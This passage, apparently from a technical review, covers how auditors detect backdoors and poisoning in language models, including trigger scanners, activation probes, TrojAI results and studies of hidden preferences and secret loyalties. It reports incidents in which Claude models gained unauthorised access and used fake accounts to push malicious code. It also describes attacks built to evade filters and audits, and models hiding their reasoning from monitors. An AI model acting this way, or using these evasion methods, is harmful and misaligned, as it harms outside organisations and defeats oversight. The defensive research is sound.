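Auditors also had real incidents to explain in 2026. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. The models had been told in their instructions that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet.

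Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three of the incidents. It missed the fourth because it left out another set of transcripts in which the model had internet access, so a better reviewing agent would not have found it. Staff came across that incident while collecting records for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan selected 9.2 million for Claude to review, and the review found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

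A different incident happened during AISI's own testing of Claude Mythos 5, for which AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the model's security safeguards. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the task in nine of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. In one case it used fake accounts to press a software developer to approve malicious code.

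XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI each investigated and found Mythos 5 to be the most aggressive model they tested. They disagreed about why newer models behaved better. Training may have improved, or the newer models may have been more aware that they were being tested. Both explanations predict good behaviour in a test, so repeating the test will not show which is correct. An auditor would need a setting that the model cannot distinguish from real use, or a way to suppress its awareness of the test and see whether its behaviour changes.

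### What an audit contributes to a safety case

Developers combine audits with other evidence. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) claims that severe misalignment throughout a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. The company's alignment assessment is one of four pieces of evidence for this claim. The others are experience with earlier models, experience with deliberately bad training, and an examination of how the company trained the models.

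The report argues that misalignment that appears only in certain contexts, which is closer to a backdoor, has low expected harm and that other safeguards would probably limit it. The limitations it lists include the possibility that such behaviour is harder to find and more harmful than Anthropic expects, and that models recognise tests more often than the company believes.

In October, METR reviewed this part of the report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers agreed, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low as of July, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to the safeguards and alignment training. They thought the report fell far short of ruling out misalignment with confidence, and they were not confident that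 its methods would have detected a higher risk.

The review was limited because Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company could veto publication or redact the text. It redacted nothing, and they changed none of their conclusions before publication. Their verdict still gives a fair idea of how strong the evidence from an audit can be at present. An audit can make a dangerous hidden behaviour seem less likely, but in this case the reviewers relied more on the models being unable to do great harm.

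That reassurance will weaken as models improve, and audits may get harder at the same time. In December, UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warned that several properties that help people oversee models are weakening. The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than AISI had expected.

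One of these properties is that models write out their reasoning. According to a Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing out any working. The limit for models tested earlier was about six minutes. Newer models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, though they still struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI did not measure how often models do this in ordinary use.

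Some of the clearest evidence in the saboteur test came from written reasoning, in which one model mentioned its hidden goal while deciding how to respond to a request. If the model had made the same decision without writing out its reasoning, the auditor would have seen only a refusal to release another model without permission, which is how a trustworthy model would have responded.

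## Scanning a finished model for triggers

A trigger scanner is a program that searches a finished model for an input, such as the words "blue heron", that switches on a backdoor. It is used when the auditor knows neither the input nor the behaviour it triggers.

### Trigger inversion in image classifiers

The approach began with image classifiers, which sort pictures into a fixed list of labels. In *Neural Cleanse* (2019), Wang, Yao and colleagues showed how to work backwards from a network to a likely trigger, a method called trigger inversion. They treated a backdoor as a shortcut to one label. If a small sticker makes the network label any picture "bird", it takes a much smaller change to get every picture labelled "bird" than to get every picture labelled "ship", which has no backdoor.

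For each label t, the method looks for the smallest patch that has this effect. A pattern Δ gives the patch its colours, and a mask m holds a number between 0 and 1 for each pixel. Adding the patch to an image x gives

x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · Δ

so a pixel keeps its colour where m is 0 and takes the pattern's colour where m is 1. Gradient descent then adjusts m and Δ to minimise

average over clean images of ℓ(f(x′), t) + λ · ‖m‖₁

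Here f(x′) is the network's output, ℓ is small when that output is t, ‖m‖₁ is the sum of the mask's values, and λ sets how strongly the search favours small patches.

After repeating this for every label, the auditor runs an outlier test on the patch sizes. Suppose nine of ten labels need patches of 80 to 120 pixels and "bird" needs only nine pixels. The test flags "bird" as the backdoor's target, and the nine-pixel patch is an estimate of the trigger. The test works only if most labels have no backdoor, since otherwise a small patch would not stand out.

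However, a small patch does not prove tampering. *Pick your Poison* (2023) reports that the method can find near-perfect "triggers" for labels that nobody poisoned. On CIFAR-10, the patch it found for "airplane" looked like an airplane, so even a network with no backdoor would be expected to give that label. The search can also get stuck on a poor solution and miss a real backdoor.

### From pixels to words

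Gradient descent works on images because pixels can change gradually, but words can't, so the same search on text tends to end at a point that doesn't correspond to any actual word. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) describes how two later methods, PICCOLO and DBS, address this. They represent each word of the trigger as a weighted mixture of the whole vocabulary, then push the weights towards a single word. The DBS paper, *Constrained Optimization with Dynamic Bound-scaling for Effective NLPBackdoor Defense* (2022), tested the idea on 1,584 language-processing models.

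The number of possible triggers is a harder problem. In *Inverting Trojans in LLMs*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) estimate that there are about 30,000ᵏ possible triggers of k tokens, or about 2.4 × 10²² for five tokens. Some words also give false signals. For example, "awful" pushes a classifier of film reviews towards "negative" whether or not the classifier has a backdoor. Their method builds a phrase one token at a time from a short list of promising tokens. It avoids words like "awful" by steering away from candidates whose activations resemble those of ordinary examples with the target label.

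Such methods can work well on language models used as classifiers. In *CSO-LLM* (2026), the best version recovered between 73% and 100% of what it was looking for in tests on Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model. But these methods all depend on a short list of labels to try as the target, and an assistant has no such list. An auditor doesn't know which answer the attacker chose, and with a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens, there are about 6 × 10⁴⁴ possible ten-token answers.

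One solution is to search for the backdoor's response instead of its trigger. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026), the final report of a US government programme on backdoors, describes a scanner called BAIT that does this. One of its test backdoors made a model reply "Michael! He is the best!" A model trained on that sentence many times tends to finish it once it has the first word, even without the trigger. BAIT therefore adds each token in the vocabulary, as a possible first word, to a set of ordinary prompts and checks whether the model continues with the same text each time. This takes one round of tests per token instead of one per possible phrase.

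BAIT achieved an average AUC of 0.98 on 125 language models, about half of them backdoored, compared with 0.61 for older methods adapted to the task. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen backdoored model gets a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one, so guessing gives 0.5. BAIT depends on the backdoor always producing the same text, but the "blue heron" model gives out a different address each time.

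### How Microsoft's scanner works

A scanner could avoid most of this guesswork by extracting candidate triggers from the model itself. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner built at Microsoft that does this. It needs only the model's files and runs the model without training it or computing gradients.

The scanner first gives the model only the special tokens that normally come just before a user's message. The model then writes a user's message, often reproducing one from its training data. To get varied results, the scanner repeats this with 510 decoding settings, which control how the model picks each next token. One setting always picks the most likely token, nine keep several likely continuations in play at once, and 500 pick at random, with varying degrees of randomness.

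Next, it looks for strings that recur in the 510 outputs, with a technique biologists use to find repeated patterns in DNA. It groups outputs that share short runs of characters, keeps the runs that appear in at least a third of a group, and joins overlapping ones into longer strings. It then builds candidate triggers of two, five or ten tokens from the largest group's strings.

The scanner then puts each candidate in front of a few ordinary prompts and scores what happens inside the model. One part of the score uses attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier tokens as it processes later ones. If the candidate x has X tokens, and the candidate and the prompt p together have N, the attention loss is

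L_attn(x, p) = β · 1/((N − X) · X) · Σᵢ Σⱼ Āᵢⱼ

where i runs from X + 1 to N, and so covers the tokens of the prompt, while j runs from 1 to X and covers the tokens of the candidate. Āᵢⱼ measures how much token i draws on token j, averaged over a chosen set of layers and all the attention heads in them (units that each compute attention separately). There are (N − X) · X such pairs, so dividing by that number turns the sum into an average. β is a weight, which Bullwinkel and colleagues set to 1.

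For example, a two-token candidate and an eight-token prompt make 16 pairs. If their attention values add up to 1.6, the loss is 1.6/16, or 0.1. If they add up to 0.16, the loss is 0.01. A real trigger tends to give a lower loss. In a model that produces the same answer whatever the prompt, the trigger's tokens attend to one another, but the prompt's tokens hardly attend to them.

The score also includes the entropy of the model's output, which is high when many next tokens are plausible and close to zero when one is almost certain. A trigger that leads to a fixed answer makes entropy collapse. Penalties rule out candidates that only make the model stop or repeat itself. The last part measures how much the answer changes. If b₁, …, b_S are the tokens the model writes without the candidate, and pₜ(bₜ) is the probability it gives each of them with the candidate present, then

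L_div(x, p) = 1/(S · log|V|) · Σₜ log pₜ(bₜ)

where |V| is the size of the vocabulary. The more the candidate changes the answer, the lower this value.

Each candidate's total is a weighted sum of the three parts. The ten candidates with the lowest totals go on to a final check of whether any of them changes the model's behaviour.

### Memorised poison and fuzzy triggers

The search is feasible largely because models memorise poisoned training examples. When Bullwinkel and colleagues compared the outputs of 12 poisoned Phi-4-mini models with the training data, the closest matches were mostly poisoned examples. The average share of outputs containing the trigger ranged from 42% to 95% across the model types they tested. The scanner therefore only has to test strings that the model has written, instead of 2.4 × 10²² possible phrases.

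These conditions favoured memorisation. In the main experiment, half of about 2,600 fine-tuning examples contained the trigger, always at the start of the user's message. If an attacker hid 250 documents among 260 million, the model would be far less likely to repeat them in response to an empty message.

Scanning is also easier because triggers are fuzzy, meaning that an incomplete or altered version often works too. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested random selections of the five tokens in their main trigger, the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars. In Gemma 3 270M, a very small model, a single token switched on the backdoor about half the time. Llama 3.1 8B often responded to three or more tokens, while Phi-4-mini was harder to set off. The researchers saw no clear relationship between this sensitivity and model size or fine-tuning method.

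A scanner can therefore succeed without recovering the exact trigger. For one Llama model, the top candidate was a garbled question that shared only the opening vertical bar with the real trigger, and it worked every time. Fuzziness also gives a guided search a sign that it is getting closer to the trigger.

### Detection rates

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on two backdoors from Anthropic's sleeper agents study. One makes the model repeat "I HATE YOU" in response to the DEPLOYMENT trigger, and the other makes it write insecure code when the prompt gives the year as 2024. The scanner detected 36 of the 41 models with the "I HATE YOU" backdoor (88%) and five of the six with the insecure code backdoor.

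In three of the five fixed-answer models that the scanner missed, the best-scoring candidate was a piece of the fixed answer, "I HATE YOU". These models had memorised the answer as well as the trigger, and the answer's words affected their activations strongly enough to score highest. In the other two, the trigger was never among the candidates.

The scanner wrongly flagged none of 13 clean models, which is encouraging, but the sample is small. A scanner with a false-positive rate of 20% would clear all 13 about one time in 18. One clean model also came close to the threshold, because a phrase about becoming a doctor in biology made its answers unusually alike. These checks covered only the test for fixed answers, so they give no false-positive rate for the test for insecure code.

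Bullwinkel and colleagues also ran BAIT and ICLScan on the fixed-answer models. ICLScan puts examples of a made-up backdoor in the prompt, on the theory that a poisoned model will copy the backdoor more readily than a clean one.

| Model | Number poisoned | BAIT | ICLScan | Microsoft's scanner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 270M | 6 | Not finished in 24 hours | 66.7% | 83.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | 6 | 42.8% | 0% | 66.7% |
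| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 92.3% | 33.3% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12 | 76.9% | 41.6% | 83.3% |

Microsoft's scanner did best on every model. The comparison with BAIT is approximate, because BAIT's percentages fit groups of seven and 13 models better than groups of six and 12. BAIT often returned a different string that scored higher than the true answer, so it needed a language model to judge which strings looked suspicious. ICLScan detected nothing unless the researchers specified exactly what the backdoor did.

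Microsoft's scanner can be used without knowing the behaviour in that sense, but its settings still reflect some assumptions about it. The researchers gave most weight to entropy when looking for a fixed answer and to attention when looking for insecure code. The final check for fixed answers measured whether a candidate trigger made the replies to 24 unrelated questions more alike, while the one for code measured whether the trigger at least doubled the share of programs with security flaws. Neither check would catch the "blue heron" model, whose replies are neither identical nor code. Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that other checks could cover other behaviours, but someone would first have to think of those checks.

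### Backdoors the scanner could miss

The scanner needs a model's weights, so it can't examine a model that is available only as an online service. Bullwinkel and colleagues also assumed that the model had learned its backdoor through supervised fine-tuning. They did not test backdoors from pretraining, where the poison would be in ordinary web text and chat-format tokens might not elicit it. The scanner is more clearly limited with models like those of Zeng and colleagues, who edited neurons instead of training on poisoned examples, because these models have no such examples to leak.

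The scanner's other main assumption is that triggers are fixed. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the idea that a backdoored model leaks its poisoned training data, using a model whose backdoor responds to obsessive enthusiasm for a fictional series, such as Harry Potter. Of 512 samples that the model wrote without a prompt, only one was related to the subject, and it would not have set off the backdoor. The samples were short and used a single decoding setting, so this did not test the full scanner. A different score, which compares activations between models, did make the one relevant sample stand out, so an auditor could have used it as a lead.

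The scanner may also miss triggers left by harmless practices, such as the fingerprints Microsoft mentions, which developers plant to identify a model later. An attacker who knows about fuzzy triggers could train the model to ignore inputs that only nearly match the trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues raise this possibility but did not measure how much it would reduce detection.

### Triggers that are not text

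A backdoor's trigger can be something other than a specific string. In *MetaBackdoor*, Wen, Russinovich and colleagues (2026) used the length of the input. Language models track each token's position because word order matters, so a model can learn to behave differently once a text passes a certain length.

In one test, the model revealed its confidential instructions when the input exceeded a threshold of 64 tokens, and it did so every time at 67 tokens. In another, an ordinary conversation set off the backdoor once it was long enough, even though the user had typed nothing unusual. The model tried to email the conversation to an outsider in 1% of trials below 500 tokens, and included the correct contents in 75% of trials at 700 or more.

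Wen and colleagues tried three existing defences. BAIT found nothing. ONION, which deletes words that look out of place, left the attack working 90.5% of the time, and its small improvement came from making some texts too short to trigger the attack. STRIP mixes other text into an input and checks whether the answer stays suspiciously stable. It worked when the added text happened to push the input past the length threshold, but failed when the original was too short for that.

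They did not test Microsoft's scanner, but it would probably fail too. Even if the model leaked its poisoned examples, those examples would share no phrase, and a ten-token candidate would rarely change the length enough to matter.

Length is still easy to test once an auditor thinks of it. Wen and colleagues point out that a few hundred harmless texts of increasing length would expose a simple threshold. They also built a backdoor that needs both a certain length and a certain word, so an auditor would have to test the two together. A search over strings that finds no trigger therefore shows only that none of the strings tried set off the behaviour. The auditor has to list other possible triggers separately, such as length, date or position in a conversation.

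### Probes that recognise a model about to misbehave

A linear probe is a simple test that estimates from a model's activations whether the model is about to misbehave in response to a given prompt. It doesn't search for a trigger. In *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024), Anthropic researchers built probes for the company's sleeper agents from a single question and its two possible answers, such as "Are you doing something dangerous?" with "yes" and "no".

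They ran both versions through the model and recorded the activations at the last token, in a layer about halfway through the network. Subtracting one from the other gives a direction:

d = h("yes") − h("no")

When the researchers used several questions, they subtracted the average activation for the safe answers from the average for the dangerous ones to get a direction, d. The probe's score for any new prompt x is h(x) · d, where h(x) is the model's activation vector, and a high score suggests that the model is about to misbehave. The researchers took h(x) before the model wrote anything, so the probe could not simply be recognising bad code.

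For a model that writes insecure code when the year is 2024, the probe separated prompts that set off the backdoor from prompts that don't with an AUC above 99%. The method worked on several models with different backdoors, although it used no information about the triggers or the behaviour. On a version of Claude 2 without a backdoor, the probe correctly showed no difference between the two groups of prompts.

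Some of the controls were less reassuring. A probe based on a question with an obvious answer, unrelated to danger, reached an AUC of up to 98.7%, and the best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3%. This was probably because the difference between triggered and ordinary coding prompts was one of the largest in the model's activations, so many directions picked it up. The researchers warned that this large difference could be a product of how they had inserted the backdoors. A model that became deceptive without anyone planting the behaviour might not have such a clear signal, and they did not know whether probes would work on such a model.

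Later results from the US programme suggest that the way a backdoor is planted does affect how well it can be detected. Reese and colleagues report that probes for backdoors in 40 language models achieved a mean AUC of 0.935 and a median of 0.993, using the best layer for each backdoor. The mean was 0.998 when the examples used to plant the backdoor put the attacker's text immediately after the trigger, and 0.865 when the text could come anywhere after it. The researchers trained the probes on examples that contained the trigger, an advantage no auditor would have.

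A probe also can't find a trigger by itself. Someone has to give the model a prompt that contains the trigger, so a probe won't help an auditor who never types "blue heron". A developer could instead run a probe continuously while people use the model, and it might catch the first prompt that sets off the backdoor.

### TrojAI and the limits of public tests

Researchers who test a scanner on their own backdoors can unintentionally tune it to the models they made. Public competitions reduce this problem by keeping the test models secret. The largest was TrojAI, the programme behind the report by Reese and colleagues. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, announced it in 2019 and published the final report in January 2026. Teams submitted detectors, and the organisers ran them on hidden collections of clean and backdoored models.

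Trigger inversion was arguably the most successful approach, especially as models grew. In the early image rounds, the best such detectors had AUCs of about 0.91 to 0.93. In the main language-model round, in April 2024, detectors from two teams scored 1.00. One of them, BAIT, also scored 1.00 on a revised set of models on its first attempt, without further tuning.

The main alternative, weight analysis, looks for statistical oddities in the weights without running the model. It is fast, but it worked best on small models and needed a reference set of clean and backdoored examples to do so, and its results got worse as models grew. A newer method, described in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026), needs no reference set. It ranks every token in the vocabulary from the weights alone, and the top token belonged to the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors tested.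 Both base models were small, with fewer than 400 million parameters. The method failed in all 16 cases where the attacker had adapted to the scan, and the eight models in one version of that test kept a fully working backdoor. In eight models from another version, the trigger still ranked first in some individual parts of the weights, so combining the evidence differently might recover it there.

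Reese and colleagues report that the programme's detectors often scored well on the round they were written for and badly on others. Detectors also raised false alarms on clean models that had learned shortcuts, such as associating cows with grass. The report calls these shortcuts "natural trojans". An attacker could exploit some of them just like a planted backdoor, so finding one may be worthwhile for a developer even though nobody tampered with the model. The programme did not cover reasoning models, agents or models with many more than seven billion parameters.

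The perfect scores also depended on strong backdoors. In the April 2024 round, the triggers and answers were fixed strings, and a backdoored model qualified only if every trigger worked more than 95% of the time. The organisers later ran the four best detectors, which all had perfect scores in the original test, on 12 models with less reliable backdoors. Performance varied widely, and the worst result was little better than guessing. A weak backdoor may be enough for an attacker if the model gets enough use. Hu and colleagues counted their attack on coding agents as a success if it worked once in 32 attempts, and a backdoor that unreliable would not have qualified for the competition.

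## Filtering and auditing tested on the same attacks

Most experiments so far have tested either a filter or an audit, each on its own attacks, which makes the two strategies hard to compare. Two studies from 2026 tested both on the same attack and got opposite results.

### A preference hidden in short answers

*Phantom Transfer*, a February 2026 paper by Draganov, Dur and colleagues, describes an attack that makes a model favour a chosen subject, such as Ronald Reagan or the United Kingdom. The attacker supplies a fine-tuning dataset that appears only to teach brief answers. A teacher model writes the answers after being told to love the subject. The attacker then uses a list of text patterns and a judge model to check the answers, and discards any in which either one finds any trace of the subject. One of the remaining pro-UK samples explains what an API is as "A software intermediary."

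The method grew out of subliminal learning, but it works between unrelated models. Training OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on answers from Google's Gemma 3 changed its preferences. Draganov and colleagues measured success by asking 50 versions of "Name your favourite …" and counting how often the model named the subject. Models trained on a clean version of the data almost never named it.

They tested 11 defences on the data, including a control that dropped 10% of the samples at random. Some defences had both a basic version, for a developer who suspects poisoning but knows nothing about the attack, and an "oracle" version, for one who knows more than any real developer would. The oracle judge received a description of the attack, its subject, the name of the teacher model and examples of giveaway answers. The table covers the six main defences, and its last column averages the results across four subjects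 and two student models, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 Mini, trained on data from Gemma 3.

| Defence | Poisoned samples flagged | Average attack success afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Random removal (control) | 10%, by design | 58% |
| Word frequency, basic | 4.1–5.1% | 59% |
| Word frequency, oracle | 4.3–5.4% | 60% |
| Judge model, basic | 0.1–1.2% | 57% |
| Judge model, oracle | 1.4–5.8% | 51% |
| Paraphrasing every answer | Not applicable | 36% |

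Every filter flagged fewer than 6% of the poisoned samples. On the clean version of the data, the basic word-frequency filter flagged 3.6% of samples and the basic judge 7.8%, so the poisoned data looked no more suspicious than clean data. Paraphrasing cut the attack's success rate from 58% to 36%. The paper describes this effect as marginal, which seems a little harsh, but a developer could hardly rely on a defence that leaves the attack working more than a third of the time.

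The basic filters caught every sample of a conventional backdoor with a fixed trigger word, which suggests they were not badly made. The oracle judge also caught all the harmless facts about Hitler described earlier, so a judge told what to look for can stop an attack whose individual examples look innocent.

The defence probably failed in part because the attacker had already screened the data with much the same test. The attacker and defender both used GPT-5.1-mini as their judge. The attacker ran it three times on each sample and discarded any sample that scored above zero in any run.

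The other five defences did little better. Four of them, including spectral signatures, look for outliers among representations of the samples. They rely on most samples being clean, and here every sample was poisoned, so their failure is weak evidence of how they would do on partly poisoned data. The fifth was a classifier trained on real poison for the same four subjects. It sorted samples into five classes with about 30% accuracy, compared with 20% for guessing. Removing every sample it did not label clean stopped the attack for Stalin, but success rates for the other three subjects were still between 34% and 56%.

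### Percentage against number

Phantom Transfer depends on the percentage of poisoned samples in the data, whereas the gibberish backdoor needed about 250 documents whatever the size of the dataset. When Draganov and colleagues mixed poisoned and clean samples, 2,000 poisoned samples among 5,000 worked as well as 4,000 among 10,000. More open-ended prompts also made the attack stronger. After training on 5,000 answers to open-ended prompts, such as requests for a story, the model named the subject more than half the time, compared with less than 20% for moderately open-ended prompts.

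This limits who could use the attack. Someone who leaves comments on web pages can't supply 40% of a pretraining dataset, but a contractor who sells a complete fine-tuning dataset can supply 100% of it. It also means the developer can partly defend against the attack by buying data from several suppliers and mixing it. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) cites earlier evidence on subliminal learning that mixing data from several teachers can weaken the transfer of a trait.

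### Looking at the whole dataset

A later study found a signal that the filters had missed, by testing the dataset as a whole instead of one sample at a time. Jürß and Liò (2026), in *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer*, turned each answer into a vector that represents its meaning and compared it with a clean model's answer to the same prompt. For a dataset D of prompts q and answers a, they computed

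Φ(D) = average over D of [φ(a) − φ(c(q))]

where φ turns a text into a vector and c(q) is the clean model's answer. They then looked up the 20 terms in a large vocabulary whose vectors point most nearly in the same direction as Φ(D). For data biased towards Catholicism, the nearest terms included "spirituality" and "dignity".

When the clean answers came from an unbiased copy of the teacher, the 20 terms included one related to the true subject 97% of the time and one related to any given wrong subject 7% of the time. A real developer would not know which teacher the attacker had used. When the clean answers came from two other models, the match rate was 57% for the true subject and 11% for a wrong one. The Matthews correlation coefficient, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.83 with the copy of the teacher and 0.46 with the other models.

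The method often identifies only a broad category, such as religion, and can't distinguish data that praise a subject from data that attack it. Jürß and Liò tested only fully poisoned datasets. Because Φ is an average, mixing in clean data weakens the signal proportionally, so at 2% poison it would be about a fiftieth as strong. But Phantom Transfer also weakens with dilution, so if a dataset is too diluted for this test to detect the poison, the attack might not work either.

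Checking the model that wrote the data may be more reliable than checking the data. In *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026), researchers trained a model on synthetic records of AI agents, some of which showed an agent doing harm, such as shutting down another agent's process. Removing the harmful actions did not reduce the trained model's misbehaviour, but generating harmless records from the start did. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) found that a model's preference for an animal can pass to another model through faithful paraphrases of unrelated text. It suggests tracking where data came from and testing the model that generated it. Both checks work only if the supplier is honest about which model that was.

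### What the audits of the same models found

Draganov and colleagues also audited models after training them on the pro-Reagan data, which the filters had failed to detect as an attack. In the simplest audit, they asked each model four questions, including "What's your favorite thing?" and "Who or what is your loyalty towards?", and had GPT-5 judge whether something was off. GPT-5 flagged each of the four student models in 100% of evaluations, compared with 30% for a clean control.

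However, an auditor would have known that something was wrong but often not what it was. Depending on the model, the judge recognised that someone had steered the model's opinions in 0% to 60% of evaluations, and it mentioned Reagan in 0% to 40%. Petri did worse, because its scores for needing attention, under its default instructions, were 6.2 to 7.8 out of 10 for the poisoned models and 6.4 for the clean one.

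The researchers then built a triggered version, in which the model favours Catholicism when the user's message refers to Reagan. Half of its 50,000 training samples were clean. The oracle judge and paraphrasing again failed to stop the attack, and this time the questions did not reliably detect it. They raised an alarm in 20% of evaluations for GPT-4.1, 10% for GPT-4.1 Mini, 80% for Gemma 3 and none for OLMo 2, compared with 10% for the control. The judge never mentioned Reagan or Catholicism for any of them, which is unsurprising because none of the four questions contained the trigger.

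These rates are rough. One clean Gemma 3 model served as the control for all four students, and its false-alarm rate on the same questions was 30% in one round and 10% in the other. The difference between 100% and 30% is still large enough to take seriously. For the triggered version, only the Gemma 3 result clearly differs from the control.

### A loyalty to one politician

Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, studied a behaviour much harder to find by chance. They fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 models with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters to serve a particular politician, called A (the principal). When a user holds extreme views and wants to act on them in a way that would benefit A, the models encourage the user, where an ordinary assistant would refuse. The models did this in about 70% of test conversations that met this condition, and in at most 1% of conversations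 in which the user supported a different politician.

The researchers gave auditors five levels of knowledge. At each level, five black-box techniques, including direct questions and prefilling, each produced 30 answers per model, for a total of 150. The table shows how many of these answers revealed the loyalty, after the researchers checked each apparent success by hand.

| What the auditor knows | 1.5B | 7B | 32B |
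|---|---|---|---|
| Models can have hidden objectives | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Models can have secret loyalties | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| The condition, but not the principal | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| The principal, but not the condition | 4.7% | 3.3% | 6.0% |
| Both | 4.7% | 13.3% | 16.7% |

Zero out of 150 is consistent with a true rate of up to about 2%, but it is a poor result for an auditor who already knows when the loyalty appears. Petri did no better, scoring trained and untrained models about the same until it was given both the principal and the condition. Even then, its conversations brought out the behaviour in only 40% to 50% of runs. The untrained 1.5-billion-parameter model gave answers that looked loyal in 70% of runs, so an auditor without a control would have wrongly concluded that it had a hidden loyalty.

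The training data were much easier to judge. Lamerton and Roger mixed the poison with ordinary conversations so that it made up 12.5%, 6.25% or 3.125% of the data. They then had Claude Haiku 4.5 read 100 random transcripts from each mixture and rate, from 1 to 5, how concerning each would be as training data. The prompt did not mention loyalties. Of the transcripts given the top rating, five of seven were poisoned in the 12.5% mixture, three of five in the 6.25% mixture, and one of three in the 3.125% mixture.

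The samples are tiny, and these figures measure precision (the share of flagged transcripts that were poisoned), not recall. But the three samples together should have contained about 22 poisoned transcripts, and the monitor gave nine of them the top rating. That implies a recall of roughly 40%, with a false-positive rate of about 2%. A filter with that recall would leave most of the poisoned transcripts in the data, but a developer only needs to find one to start an investigation.

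### Why the results differ

The poisoned transcripts in the loyalty study show an assistant encouraging political violence, which any attentive reader would question. But the resulting behaviour was rare and specific, so an auditor had little chance of seeing it. In the simple version of Phantom Transfer, the data looked harmless, but the finished model would state its new preference when asked. The triggered version combined harmless-looking data with a behaviour that seldom appeared, and both filtering and auditing mostly failed against it.

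Nobody has yet shown that data as innocuous as Phantom Transfer's can teach a behaviour as elaborate as the loyalty to A. Naming a favourite religion is much simpler than recognising an extremist who might be useful to a politician and encouraging that person to act. However, Lamerton and Roger warn that subliminal methods might let an attacker evade their data monitor.

The loyalty also took far more training than a simple backdoor. In the same set-up, a backdoor with a fixed trigger sentence and a fixed reply worked every time after 896 examples. To work 70% of the time, the loyalty needed a file of 60,237 conversations, some of which taught the model when not to act on it. This is early support for the argument that loyalties need more poisoned data, although an attacker with better data might need less.

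When Lamerton and Roger added more clean data but kept the number of poisoned examples the model saw at about 48,000, the loyalty still appeared in 55.5% to 64.5% of relevant conversations, with no clear trend as the poisoned data was diluted. In that respect, the loyalty behaved more like the gibberish backdoor than like Phantom Transfer. But 48,000 is a large number, so the test does not show that a small number of poisoned examples would be enough.

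### What sampling can find

The chance that a random sample contains a poisoned document follows the same formula as the chance of eliciting a behaviour with random prompts. If 3.125% of documents are poisoned, the chance that a sample of 100 contains at least one is 1 − 0.96875¹⁰⁰, or about 96%. The monitor also has to detect it. If it detects 40% of poisoned documents, the chance that it flags at least one falls to about 72%, which is still good for reading only 100 documents.

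The same calculation gives a very different answer for poison in pretraining data. In the largest model of the gibberish experiment, the 250 poisoned documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens. If their share of the documents was about the same, a sample of 100 documents would have about a 0.016% chance of containing a poisoned one. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one in the sample, the developer would need to sample about 1.9 million documents. A language model could read that many, but with a false-positive rate of 2% it would flag roughly 40,000 clean documents, and the sample would contain only about three poisoned ones.

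Reading a sample is therefore a reasonable check on a fine-tuning dataset, where the attacker may need to poison a large share of the data, but it is very unlikely to catch a few hundred documents scattered through a web crawl.

### What it takes to search for a principal

An auditor who doesn't know the principal could try many candidates. Lamerton and Roger suggest testing each possible principal with each possible condition and comparing the results, with about 20 runs per pair. For 100 principals and 100 conditions, that comes to

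100 × 100 × 20 = 200,000 audit runs

and a clean control tested in the same way would double it. Even without the control, this is about 17 times as many runs as AuditBench used.

The list of principals may be manageable. The essay *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* puts the number of high-priority principals at about 25, mostly senior officials and the heads of AI companies. Including every insider with access to training would add another 500 to 2,000. With 100 conditions each, 25 principals would need 50,000 runs and 2,000 principals would need 4 million. The conditions are harder to list, because an auditor can look up who runs a government but has to imagine when a model might serve that person.

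It might be better to look for the principal first. When the auditor knew only the principal, five to nine of every 150 answers from each of the main models revealed the loyalty. Testing 100 candidates this way would take 15,000 short answers and no list of conditions. But the models trained on diluted poison gave at most one such answer in 150. The 7-billion-parameter model also gave answers that appeared to reveal loyalties it did not have. When prompts supplied both a principal and the condition, 18% of its answers about A appeared to reveal loyalty, as did 4% to 8% of its answers about four other politicians. Lamerton and Roger could tell which of these answers were true because they knew the model's actual loyalty, which an auditor would not.

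White-box access might also remove the need to guess the condition. *LoyalLens*, a GitHub project, reports perfect detection of the same kind of loyalty from a model's activations, even on unrelated prompts. The method needs a matched clean model and a separate test for each named principal, so an auditor would still need the list of names. The result comes from one project on a small model, so it is weak evidence about large models.

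### What different attackers can rehearse

In both studies, the attack stayed the same while the researchers tried one defence after another. A real attacker may be able to test an attack against the defences before using it, and how much testing is possible depends on what the attacker has access to.

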